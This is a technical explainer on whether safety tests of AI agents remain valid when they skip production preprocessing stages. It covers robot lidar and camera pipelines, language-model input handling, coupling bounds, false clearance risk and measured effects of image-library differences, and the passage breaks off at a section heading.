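# Does testing AI agents on inputs that skip production preprocessing give valid safety results?

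## What happens to an input before an AI agent acts on it?

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, such as a robot that walks, a car that steers, or a language model that sends emails and runs programs. Its policy is the learned rule that turns inputs into actions. The policy almost never receives exactly what the sensor measured or the user typed, because other software first discards bad readings, averages noisy ones, compresses, crops and rescales data, screens for forbidden content, and converts the rest to the format the policy expects. Preprocessing is everything done to an input between its source and the policy. The production pipeline is the exact chain of preprocessing stages that runs in the deployed product, including their versions and settings.

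Safety tests often use a test pipeline whose stages differ from those in production. A simulator may give a robot's policy a perfect map of the ground, and a tester may send prompts straight to a language model, bypassing the product's input filters. Whether the results hold for the deployed system depends largely on what the missing stages would have done to the input.

### A robot's range sensor

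*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes every step between the lidar on a small wheeled robot, which measures distances with laser light, and the part of the policy that has to avoid collisions. The lidar produces 1,080 distances per full circle, at ranges up to 12 metres, but the policy accepts only 11 numbers, each between 0 and 3 metres, for the half-circle ahead.

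The software first picks the beam closest to each of 11 evenly spaced directions and averages its reading with those of its valid neighbours, typically two on either side. It then averages over the last three to five scans, which arrive about ten times a second. Where there is no valid reading, it fills in the maximum, 3.0 metres. Finally, it clips all values to between 0 and 3 metres.

With those settings, at most 55 of the 1,080 measurements in a scan influence the policy. A beam lost on a shiny surface can reach the policy as 3.0 metres, the same value as a beam down an empty corridor. The five-scan average exists because single lidar readings drop out and jump around. If an obstacle suddenly appears at 0.2 metres in a direction that used to read 3, the average is 2.44 metres at first and takes four more scans to fall to 0.2. A simulator that supplies 11 clean distances has none of these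 effects.

Walking robots usually also need state estimation, which means computing quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as the robot's own position. *PGTT* (2025) describes a pipeline that combines lidar and motion-sensor data to track a four-legged robot's position and builds a grid of ground heights around it. The pipeline then fills gaps in the grid with a median filter and samples 11 by 9 points for a policy that runs 50 times a second. An error in the position estimate shifts the grid relative to the real ground. Many pipelines end with normalisation, which rescales each number to the range used in training.

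### A car's camera

Each pixel in a raw camera image typically records only one colour, so the image must be processed to produce a full-colour picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the conventional stages in rough order: correct the sensor's response, replace defective pixels, reconstruct full colour at each point, remove noise, adjust the white balance and colours, reduce the brightness range to what a display can show, and compress the result. The aim is a picture that looks good to people. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), errors and information losses can build up across these stages and hurt later machine-vision tasks.

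Systems compress images because cameras produce so much data. *OASIS* (2026) gives the example of Tesla's driving system, whose eight image sensors each capture 1280 by 960 pixels at 36 frames a second and 12 bits per pixel, or about 4.2 gigabits a second in total before compression. *OASIS* proposes a design that compresses images inside the sensor and adjusts how strongly it compresses the next frames based on how well the vision task is going. A test that replays stored frames to such a system would miss that adjustment.

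Stored footage may be compressed even when the car's live video is not, so a test pipeline can also contain a stage that production lacks. *Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception Tasks* (2024) is motivated by the cost of storing training footage from fleets of vehicles, which pushes developers towards lossy compression.

On the processor, software decodes the video and resizes the frames. An object detector then turns the pixels into a list of cars, cyclists and pedestrians with their positions. In many designs, the planner that chooses the car's path works from this list. The detector therefore counts as preprocessing in a test of the planner, but not in a test of the detector itself. Anyone reporting a result has to say which steps they counted as preprocessing.

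### A language-model agent's request

Suppose someone asks an assistant to clear their calendar for Friday. Products differ in the order of the stages and often keep the details private, but a typical path looks like this. A screening filter checks the message and may block it. The application adds a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, along with descriptions of the tools that the model may use. It adds the earlier conversation too, and if the whole is too long, it cuts or summarises the oldest part. A chat template then joins the separate messages into one text, with special markers for who wrote what, and a tokeniser chops that text into the numbered pieces that the model processes. (*InferBench* (2020), an early system for benchmarking deployed models, already put tokenisers in the same category as image resizing.)

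The model may output a request to search the calendar. The application runs the search, trims the result, possibly screens it, and adds it to the history. Then the model runs again.

A test can include a preprocessing stage, such as history truncation, without exercising it. If the user wrote "never delete anything without asking me" at the start of a long conversation, truncation may remove that sentence before the model handles the request about Friday. Tests that use only short conversations never trigger truncation, so they miss this problem.

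### What a safety result measures

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, provide most of the notation needed here. The world is in some state $s$, and the agent gets an observation $x$ with probability $O(x \mid s)$. Write $g$ for the preprocessing, a symbol their formulation doesn't have. The policy $\pi$ then picks its action from $g(x)$:

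$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g(x))$$

(Real pipelines average and remember, so $g$ usually depends on past observations too.) For safety, they propose counting violations separately for each of $K$ constraints over a run of $T$ steps:

$$N_k = c_k(s_1, a_1) + c_k(s_2, a_2) + \dots + c_k(s_T, a_T)$$

$N_k$ is the count for constraint $k$, and $c_k$ is the value recorded at a step where that constraint fails, for instance 1 for each collision. A safety result is a claim about one of these counts under stated conditions. Preprocessing affects every action in the sum and, through those actions, the later states, even though it doesn't appear in the formula.

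That last effect exists because agents work in a closed loop, meaning that their actions change the inputs they receive next. A robot that steps forward gets a different scan, and a language model that deletes a calendar entry gets a different calendar. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) includes this continuous feedback in its definition of AI systems that operate in the physical world. An image classifier scored on a fixed set of photographs has no such loop, so an error on one photograph doesn't change the next one.

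### Four ways to bypass a stage

A test bypasses a stage when it leaves the stage out or replaces it with something else. Leaving it out is simplest, as when a tester prompts a bare language model without the product's screening and system prompt. In a safeguards-off test, the tester deliberately switches off the filters to learn what the model does without them.

A test can also skip a preprocessing stage by supplying perfect data in place of the stage's estimate. In *LiDAR Signals for Robot Locomotion*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot whose control policy was trained on complete height maps of the ground. In simulation, with complete maps, the robot crossed gaps in 95% of trials and climbed steps and cleared hurdles in 100%. The real robot, whose software had to build the map from partial lidar scans, succeeded in 35% of trials on gaps, 0% on steps and 5% on hurdles,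 with 20 trials per obstacle.

Real motors and real ground were introduced at the same time, so the failures can't be attributed to the map alone. But a different policy from the same team, whose lidar images were encoded the same way in simulation and reality, still reached 60, 55 and 100% on hardware at the same difficulty, even though it also faced real physics. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures on steps and hurdles to ground hidden behind the obstacle and to drift in the position estimate.

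A more careful tester models the stage's errors. *PointWalker* (2026), for example, invalidates 2% of the simulated lidar points during training, adds 2% random outliers and delays the data by 40 to 60 milliseconds. In driving, a perception error model adds a real detector's typical mistakes to true object positions. The results then depend on whether the model captures the errors that matter, and simulated scores alone may not show whether it does. Liu and colleagues replayed the real sensor's irregular scan pattern in their simulator. When they trained a policy with a uniform pattern instead, keeping the number of rays and the field of view the same, simulated success stayed at 90 to 100%, but average success on hardware fell from 71.7% to 26.7%.

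The last way is to reimplement the stage, so that the test runs a second version of the same computation. The standard example, from Google's guidance on monitoring machine-learning systems, is input-preparation code that differs between training and production and so produces different numbers from the same data. *LoComposition* (2026) avoided one such risk by exporting the normalisation and the policy as a single module that the robot's controller loads.

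Tests on real hardware can still bypass production preprocessing. In the physical experiments of *LoComposition*, a motion-capture system supplied the robot's position, although the robot can run with onboard estimates. The stated purpose was to keep drift in those estimates from affecting the comparison. That is sensible for comparing gaits, but it doesn't show how the robot walks when the estimates drift.

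### Same event, different input

A pipeline mismatch is a difference between the test and production pipelines that changes the policy's input even though the world is the same. For example, an update to a car's image processing changes the numbers the policy receives on a familiar street. When a car meets snow for the first time, the world has changed. Both are forms of distribution shift, which is any difference between the inputs in testing and those in deployment. Snow calls for new data, but engineers can in principle detect a mismatch by running one recorded input through both pipelines and comparing the outputs.

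Software engineers know one form of this as training-serving skew. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, Zinkevich defines it as a difference between performance in training and in live use ("serving"). He lists three causes, which are different data handling in the two pipelines, data that changed between training and use, and feedback between model and algorithm. He also explains how to distinguish differences in data handling from changes over time. Performance always drops to some degree between held-out data and the next day's data, and that drop reflects time passing. But the same example should give exactly the same result in training and in live use, and if it doesn't, there is probably an engineering error. He advises teams to log the inputs the live model received and to share code between the pipelines.

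Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *USDB*, report that new recommendation models at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, frequently looked better in offline training and then did worse in live trials. A main cause was that the user histories in training differed from those the live system had used. Records of user actions arrive late. If a user finishes a long video at 9:01 and the record arrives at 9:20, a recommendation made at 9:05 can't use that record, but a history rebuilt the next day from timestamps alone will include it. Saving a full copy of every live input would solve the problem, but the histories grew from 50 to 100,000 actions between 2023 and 2025, which made full copies too expensive. The system now saves the most recent part of each history, plus a marker for which records had arrived when the recommendation was made, and reconstructs the rest.

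Some preprocessing mismatches are deliberate. *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a literature review, repeats the advice to keep preprocessing consistent but notes that production sometimes needs different code because it must process data quickly as it arrives.

In robotics the better-known term is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between an agent's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world. It covers more than pipeline mismatch. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) traces it to the robot's dynamics and motors, contact with the ground, sensing and state estimation, and the simulator's numerical methods. Only sensing and state estimation directly concern the policy's inputs. For these, the paper recommends matching details as small as units, timestamps and how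 a filter behaves just after start-up. Matching them all would not correct a simulator that assumes motors can deliver any torque instantly.

### Why evaluators bypass stages

Developers train and test agents in simulation mostly because doing so in the real world is slow, expensive or dangerous. Bao and colleagues estimate that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on a physical robot, with falls, wear and constant supervision. Liu and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel on one graphics card, but ran 20 trials per obstacle on hardware. Simulation also lets a tester repeat a scenario exactly and cause failures that nobody would risk on a road or in a hospital. Testing a language-model agent on live accounts is similarly risky, because a failed test can send an email or delete a file.

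Sometimes testers cannot access the preprocessing stage used in production. The robot in *LoComposition* has a built-in height map, but the manufacturer disables it in the control mode the experiment needed, so the team built another from a separate lidar. Outside evaluators of a commercial chatbot may have access to the model but be unable to see the filters around it.

### Valid for what?

A test result carries over if it holds for the deployed system, for a stated safety property and under stated conditions. Corsi and colleagues' robot shows why each must be explicit. They certified about 77% of the safety module's input space by formal analysis and used a runtime safeguard, or shield, for the rest. They reuse the certificate on hardware as long as the preprocessed readings keep to the same bounds and conventions. The certificate covers the 11 numbers the module receives, but not whether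 a 3.0 among them means open space or a lost beam.

With the shield on, the physical robot had no collisions in 18 episodes, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% with the shield off. The safety finding held up in that room, but the robot reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes, a lower rate than in simulation. If the episodes are independent, zero collisions in 18 is still compatible at the 95% level with a true collision rate of about 15% per episode.

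We therefore can't say whether a test that skips preprocessing is valid without specifying the policy, its production pipeline, the safety property, the conditions of use, and which stages the test omitted, idealised, modelled or reimplemented. We can then ask whether the result holds for that system and how often the test would produce a false clearance, a case that passes in the test but fails in deployment.

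## When can a result carry over although a stage was skipped?

The production pipeline $f$ and the test pipeline $g$ each turn the history $h$ of the world so far (its states, the raw sensor readings and the agent's past actions) into an input for the same policy $\pi$. The deployed agent picks its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid f(h))$ and the tested agent from $\pi(\cdot \mid g(h))$. The history includes the states because a simulator that supplies perfect data reads them directly. We also assume that the world responds to a given action in the same way in both settings, which sets aside the separate problem that real simulators get motors and friction wrong.

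A tester who has a safety result for $\pi$ with $g$ can justify claiming it for $\pi$ with $f$ by showing that the two agents always act identically, that their inputs differ by less than a margin that provably doesn't matter, that their actions differ only rarely, or that the test is harder than deployment.

### Identical actions

If $\pi(\cdot \mid f(h)) = \pi(\cdot \mid g(h))$ for every history that can arise in deployment, every safety result carries over. Both agents start in the same situation and choose each action with the same probabilities, so every possible run is equally likely for both. The inputs can differ. For example, a policy that brakes for anything closer than ten metres gives the same command whether the input is 4.0 or 4.1 metres.

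This argument holds exactly, but only in narrow cases. The lidar software on Corsi and colleagues' robot clips distances at 3 metres, so a test can omit the clipping without changing the result if it takes place in a room where no beam can travel further than that. Similarly, an assistant that truncates its history only beyond a certain length behaves the same in shorter conversations as one that never truncates. Such claims can be established from the code and a clear limit on the conditions, without statistics.

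It is hard to know which histories can arise in deployment, because test runs may never produce some of them. For example, the same lidar software replaces a missing reading with 3.0 metres. In a simulator that never loses a beam, that stage does nothing, so a tester who compared the pipelines on simulated inputs would find them identical. Recorded production inputs are better evidence, but they can only put an upper bound on how often the actions differ. If 10,000 independent recordings show no disagreement, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level.

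### A proven margin

Some verification tools can prove that a network's output stays the same for every input within a distance $r$ of a given one. If $f(h)$ and $g(h)$ never differ by more than $r$, and the proof covers every input that $g$ produces, then the two agents again act identically.

A margin works for rounding and perhaps light compression, but not for stages that occasionally change the input a lot. Just after an obstacle appears, the lidar robot's five-scan average can be more than 2 metres too high, and no plausible margin covers that on a 3-metre scale. A margin is even less suitable for truncated conversations, because truncation removes whole sentences.

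A policy that brakes for some inputs and drives on for others has to switch somewhere, and its margin is zero at the switching point. Engineers can avoid this problem by requiring a safe outcome instead of an identical action. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) bounds the difference between a simple mathematical model of a robot and a detailed simulator, treats that difference as a disturbance, and designs a controller that meets its specification despite it. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) represents the bound with a neural network and proves that it holds over the entire state space, including unsampled points. Both papers use a high-fidelity simulator in place of a physical robot, so the guarantee applies to a real robot only to the extent that the simulator resembles it.

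A correct proof about a network may not hold for the network as deployed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact numbers, whereas real hardware rounds, which makes the order of operations matter. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The researchers built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or the order of the arithmetic, and these misled every verifier they tested. Because they designed the networks to deceive, this shows that a proof can fail in deployment but not how often that happens with ordinary networks.

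### Actions that rarely differ

Suppose the tester can show only that the two agents rarely act differently. We can measure how much they differ by the total variation distance between their action distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of actions. Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, given the same world history.

We can compare the two agents, which are the same policy behind two pipelines, by running them side by side with shared random numbers. If two action distributions are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, there is a way to draw one action from each so that the draws differ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This technique is called coupling. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a method for training policies, uses it to compare a policy before and after an update.

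At the first step the agents share a history, so their actions match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If they match, the world moves both agents to the same next state. They then still share a history at the second step, and the argument repeats. After $T$ steps:

$$P(\text{no disagreement so far}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^T$$

Let $E$ be an unsafe event within those $T$ steps, such as a collision. Whether $E$ happens depends only on the history of the world, so in runs without a disagreement it happens to both agents or to neither. Only the remaining runs can make the two risks differ:

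$$|P_f(E) - P_g(E)| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the right-hand side is 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000. If the test found collisions in 1% of 100-step runs, the deployed agent's collision rate could be as high as 10.5%.

The exponent is there because the agents work in a closed loop, where one different action can put them in different situations. After that, the assumption about $\varepsilon$ no longer constrains whether they act alike. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) contains a closely related lemma for models that differ in how hidden states produce observations. The lemma allows policies that depend on the whole history, so it is close to the case of two pipelines.

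### Why the bound is usually too loose

The walking policy in *PGTT* runs 50 times a second, so 1,000 steps take 20 seconds. Keeping the difference in risk below one percentage point for an hour would require an $\varepsilon$ under about 6 in 100 million. To support that figure, a tester would need about 54 million independent comparisons, or about 300 hours of operation, with no disagreements. Even then, the figure would be an average, whereas the derivation assumed a limit that holds for every history.

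No proof can tighten the bound in general. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, study how wrong a policy's estimated value can be when the model of the world is slightly wrong. In older proofs, the probability that the model could misplace grew at every step until the total exceeded 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the model's distribution and the true one still overlap, which gives the same $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ as above. They also show that a simple example reaches their bound. In one world the agent stays in a good state forever, and in the other it has probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of slipping into a bad state it can't leave. A robot on a narrow ledge would match this example if its production pipeline made it step off once in a thousand steps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*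 (2026) cites this result as a reason to improve how simulators learn rather than the analysis of the gap.

Long horizons cause the same problem in training. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the theory behind *Trust Region Policy Optimization* limits each update to a total variation distance of $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. This limit is about 0.0013 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and zero for $\gamma = 1$. Safety claims often need $\gamma = 1$, because a collision at step 900 is as bad as one at step 9.

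The real difference may still be small, because the bound treats every disagreement as if it could decide whether the run ends in disaster. Many disagreements are harmless, and agents often recover from the others. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies the effect of recovery for programs that imitate an expert. If the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets, the extra cost over $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\varepsilon$ (with a cost of at most 1 per step), because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations for the rest of the run. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over right afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, provided that $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own runs.

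The same theorem applies with the tested agent as the expert and the deployed agent as the learner. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $u = 5$, the deployed agent commits at most 5 extra violations per run on average. The formula without recovery gives a bound of 1,000, which allows a violation at every step. Whether $u$ is small depends on the safety property. A robot that stumbles may regain its balance after a few strides, but an agent that deletes a file may be unable to restore it.

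Testers can also use an average in place of the worst case. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma based on the average error over the situations that a policy encounters in the simulator. Similarly, the coupling argument shows that the two pipelines' risks differ by at most the sum, over all steps, of the average distance between their action distributions in test runs. A tester can estimate this sum by sending each test run's raw inputs through both pipelines. But a simulator that gives the policy a perfect height map may never generate the lidar scans that $f$ needs as input.

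For motor commands, the $\varepsilon$ bound can be useless even when the pipelines are nearly identical. If a deterministic controller outputs 0.500 with one pipeline and 0.501 with the other, the actions differ, so the total variation distance is 1. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) notes that two systems whose outputs always differ by the same tiny amount can have an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of the difference between distributions. It proposes measuring the distance between the systems' trajectories when both get the same input. Suppose a car stays at least 0.5 metres from parked vehicles in 99% of test runs, and its test and production trajectories stay within 0.2 metres of each other in 99% of pairs. Then the deployed car stays at least 0.3 metres away in at least 98% of runs.

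Trajectories stay close only if the system doesn't amplify small errors. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the gap between two trajectories using $L$, the largest factor by which the gap can grow in one step, counting both the world's response and the policy's reaction. If each step also adds an error of size $e$, the gap after $t$ steps is at most $e(1 + L + \dots + L^{t-1})$. The gap never exceeds $10e$ when $L = 0.9$, but it can reach about $138{,}000e$ after 100 steps when $L = 1.1$.

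A developer who already has a safe policy in production can avoid comparing pipelines. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) weights logged runs of the existing policy by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. This gives an upper confidence bound on the new policy's expected cost in production before that policy is deployed. The quality of the simulator affects how much data the method needs but not whether the guarantee holds. The evidence also covers production preprocessing, as long as the logs contain the inputs exactly as the policy received them.

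The method assumes that harm scores are bounded, that the developer didn't use those logs to train or choose the new policy, and that the weights have a known cap. The cap is hard to satisfy over long runs because the weights multiply across steps. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take the logged action at each of 100 steps, the weight reaches about 13,800. Clipping such weights makes the new policy look safer than it is. The guarantee also covers only average harm, so a policy with a low bound can still cause a rare disaster.

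### A harder test

A pass also carries over if the test covers everything that could happen in deployment. Suppose a tester proves that the policy stays safe under every input error up to some size, and the production pipeline's errors never exceed that size. The policy is then safe in deployment too, even if the test skipped a preprocessing stage. Sangeerth and colleagues use the same reasoning for their controllers.

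The test has to cover the whole set of errors, which random samples don't do. A policy that passed at every lidar delay from 40 to 60 milliseconds, the range in *PointWalker*, would still be untested at 80 milliseconds. The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Outliers scattered over 2% of a scan may do little harm, but the same number along the edge of a step could hide the step.

A noisier test is not always harder. A robot may stop in front of a drop because its readings are erratic, but walk over the edge when they are clean but slightly wrong. The tester has to show that the added noise never makes the agent safer. Even then, only a pass carries over, because an agent that fails a harder test may still be safe in deployment.

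If a chatbot answering a single question does no harm with its safeguards off, that result generally carries over to production when the filters can only block things. The result is less reliable for an agent in a closed loop, because blocking changes what happens next. For example, if an output filter removes the confirmation of a payment, the agent may pay a second time, a failure that can't occur when the filter is off.

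### Which way does the error point?

Testers often can't make any of these arguments in full, but they may still be able to say which way the result is wrong. An *optimistic bypass* makes the agent look safer than it is because the skipped stage would have lost information or added errors, as with the complete height maps in Liu and colleagues' simulation. A *pessimistic bypass* makes the agent look less safe than it is because the skipped stage would have removed dangerous inputs. The usual example is prompting a model without its screening filter.

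Skipping one stage can make some risks look larger and others smaller. For example, a test without the lidar robot's averaging may exaggerate the risk from false readings and understate the risk from reacting late.

These errors can cancel out in the totals. Suppose 40 of 1,000 runs fail without a certain stage, and that the stage prevents 30 of those failures but causes 30 others. The failure rate is 4% with or without the stage, but 30 of the 960 runs that passed without it would fail with it. Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat two systems as conforming when they satisfy the same specifications, so that results for one transfer to the other. But Qin and colleagues object that two systems can satisfy a specification about equally often and still behave completely differently. The rate may be enough for an insurer who wants to know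 the number of collisions per year, but an engineer who has to approve a particular junction needs to know which cases fail.

### Agreement and false clearance

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, a study of smart-home agents, define two measures that compare results case by case. For a scenario $x$, let $V_g(x)$ be the verdict in the test and $V_f(x)$ the verdict in deployment, each for the same safety property. Verdict fidelity is the probability that they agree:

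$$VF = P[V_g(x) = V_f(x)]$$

False clearance risk is the probability that a case which passed the test fails in deployment:

$$FCR = P[V_f(x) = \text{fail} \mid V_g(x) = \text{pass}]$$

When the evidence for a verdict is missing, Zhan and colleagues record an abstention, exclude the pair from both measures, and report the number excluded. Without that number, a tester could raise the agreement rate by dropping difficult cases, and readers would not know.

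Here is an invented example with 1,000 scenarios:

| | Safe in deployment | Fails in deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the bypassed test | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Fails the bypassed test | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The verdicts agree in 951 of 1,000 scenarios, so verdict fidelity is 95.1%. Of the 980 scenarios that passed the test, 49 fail in deployment, so the false clearance risk is 5%. But the test caught only 20 of the 69 scenarios that fail in deployment, so it gave a failure rate of 2% when the true rate is 6.9%.

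The agreement rate is high mainly because failures are rare. A test that passed every case would agree with deployment in 93.1% of them, only two percentage points below the observed rate.

Chance can also produce false clearances. If every scenario independently had a 5% chance of failing in production, running the production pipeline twice would give a 5% false clearance risk, even though neither run skipped a stage. An evaluator therefore needs some repeated production runs before attributing false clearances to the skipped stage.

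Both measures depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose all 49 false clearances came from 98 scenarios with reflective surfaces. The risk would then be 50% for those scenarios and zero for the other cleared cases, and the overall figure of 5% would greatly understate the risk in a warehouse full of steel shelving. Zhan and colleagues therefore say that a value holds only for the conditions that produced it, including which property is checked, when, and with what instrument.

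### Valid for which question?

Simulation researchers have long tied validity to a purpose. Sargent (2012), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, defines validation as showing that a model is accurate enough, within its domain, for its intended application. If people use a model to answer several questions, they have to establish its validity for each one. He also says that they should set the required accuracy before they start developing the model or very early in the process. For a test that skips a stage, this would mean agreeing on an acceptable risk of false clearance before seeing any results.

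The invented test above is valid for finding bugs but not for approving a release. All 20 failures it found were real, so an engineer using it would waste no time on false alarms. But a manager who used it for approval would let 49 failures through.

Sargent calls a model invalid if it is too inaccurate under any one set of conditions in its intended domain, and he warns that success under many sets doesn't guarantee validity throughout that domain. A developer can narrow the claim, for example to rooms without reflective surfaces, but then has to keep the robot out of rooms that have them.

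Even under fixed conditions, a test can be accurate about an agent's performance and wrong about its safety. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives examples from robot arms. After moving from simulation to hardware, an arm may still place objects accurately but exceed its force limit, or still avoid collisions but with less room to recover from a mistake. Comparing success rates would not reveal either problem.

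## How much do small preprocessing differences change a model's output?

The bound in the last section depends on $\varepsilon$, a limit on how much an agent's choice of action can differ between two pipelines. The nearest measurements come mostly from computer vision, where researchers run the same image through two versions of the software and compare the network's outputs. These experiments cover single predictions, with no closed loop.

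### Swapping image libraries

*SysNoise* (2023), the broadest of these studies, trained more than 20 networks with one fixed image pipeline and then tested them with parts of that pipeline changed. It tested four JPEG decoders, 11 resizing methods from two software libraries, a different colour format and lower numerical precision. It also changed some details inside the networks and in how their outputs were processed.

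JPEG decoders don't all produce exactly the same picture from the same file. The format stores each block of pixels as a sum of cosine waves, and some libraries add the waves back together with a faster method that loses a little quality. Colour conversion also loses information. Many hardware decoders output a format that separates brightness from colour and stores the colour more coarsely, and converting that back to red, green and blue involves rounding.

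The table gives the drops for the study's 26 image classifiers, in percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| What changed | Median drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG decoder (worst alternative) | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Resizing (average over methods) | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Resizing (worst method) | 1.9 | 9.3 |
| Colour conversion | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 8-bit arithmetic in the network | 0.4 | 1.1 |
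| Rounding rule in a network layer (6 models) | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Everything combined | 4.3 | 10.0 |

MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, had the largest drop, 9.97 points, with all the preprocessing changes applied at once. The second most affected classifier lost 6.6 points, and the least affected lost 2.3.

For object detection, the largest drop in mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, was 10.67 points from a starting score of 37.4. Preprocessing probably accounts for about a third of that drop. Measured one at a time, the worst decoder, the worst resizing method and the colour conversion lowered this detector's score by a total of about 3.3 points, while changes inside the network and in the final calculation of the boxes lowered it by 7.3. Such effects need not add up exactly, but here the sum is close to the combined drop. In segmentation, where a network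 labels every pixel, each preprocessing change lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, while two changes inside the network lowered it by between 2.7 and 4.7 points each.

*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet copies produced with three decoders and six resizing methods. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, ranged from 76.7% to 78.0% depending on the resizing method. The three decoders gave results within 0.04 points of each other for all 13 networks, but a fourth, from Nvidia, differed from them by 0.7 to 2.0 points. In a separate experiment in the paper, one of the original three decoders lowered a network's accuracy by 1.1 points. It is therefore risky to assume that two decoders are equivalent because they were equivalent in someone else's test.

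Standard methods for making networks robust didn't help much. In *SysNoise*, no form of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) helped against every kind of change. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, made the drops larger for most kinds. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training did narrow the gap between resizing methods, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 75.6% with one method and 70.6% with another, while the version with the heaviest adversarial training scored 53.1% and 52.5%. The papers used different models and reference settings, which may explain why their results differ.

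Choosing the decoder or resizing method at random during training worked better in both papers. A network trained with a single resizing method scored between 72.1% and 76.6% across the six methods, and one trained on a mixture scored between 75.8% and 76.4%. Training this way only covers methods the developer thought to include.

### A line one pixel wide

Resizing can remove an object from an image. For example, a vertical cable one pixel wide can disappear when the pipeline shrinks a camera image to a quarter of its original width and height.

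Nearest-neighbour sampling keeps one column of pixels in four, so the cable survives at full contrast in one alignment out of four and disappears in the other three. Area averaging replaces each block of 4 by 4 pixels with its mean. The cable fills 4 of the 16 pixels in every alignment, so it always survives at a quarter of its contrast. A black cable (0) against a light background (200) becomes a grey line at 150. Simple bilinear sampling reads only the two columns nearest the middle of each block, so it keeps the cable at half contrast in two alignments and loses it in the other two.

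The average contrast over the four alignments is a quarter of the original in all three cases. But suppose a detector needs a contrast of at least 40. Area averaging gives the black cable a contrast of 50, so the detector always finds it, while with nearest-neighbour sampling it finds the cable a quarter of the time. A greyer cable with an original contrast of 120 drops to 30 under area averaging, so the detector never finds it, but with nearest-neighbour sampling it still does a quarter of the time. We can't say which method is safer without knowing what the camera will be looking at.

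Image libraries can give different results even when their resizing methods have the same name. Wang and colleagues shrank a synthetic 6-by-6 image to 3 by 3 with nearest-neighbour sampling in two libraries. One produced an all-black image and the other an all-white one. The researchers chose the image to exaggerate the effect, which is far smaller for photographs.

### Five phones, one picture

Accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues fixed five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room and used each to photograph the same pictures of bottles, bags and backpacks. One network with fixed weights then classified the photographs. Its accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone, but for 14 to 17% of the pictures, it was right with at least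 one phone and wrong with at least one other.

To find the cause, Cidon and colleagues varied one stage at a time:

- Saving the same photographs at three JPEG qualities changed accuracy by only half a point (54.0 to 54.5%), but 7.6% of photographs got a right answer at one quality and a wrong one at another.
- Converting raw sensor files with two different programs, as a stand-in for the phones' own image processing, did the same to 14.1% of photographs.
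- Running the network on identical files on five phones with different processors affected only 0.64%. Even that seems to come from how two of the phones decoded JPEG files, because the differences disappeared with a format that loses no information.

Cidon and colleagues conclude that image processing and compression explain most of the disagreement between phones. But when they converted raw files from an iPhone and a Samsung with the same program, disagreement fell by only about 11.5%, which fits that conclusion poorly. Perhaps phones already process their "raw" files, or perhaps lenses and sensors matter more than the paper suggests.

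A model's outputs sometimes disagree even when the pipeline stays the same. In one case, an untouched phone took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart, and the network labelled the first "bubble" and the second correctly. As with false clearances, a comparison of two pipelines therefore needs repeated runs of one of them.

### Mistakes that don't crash the app

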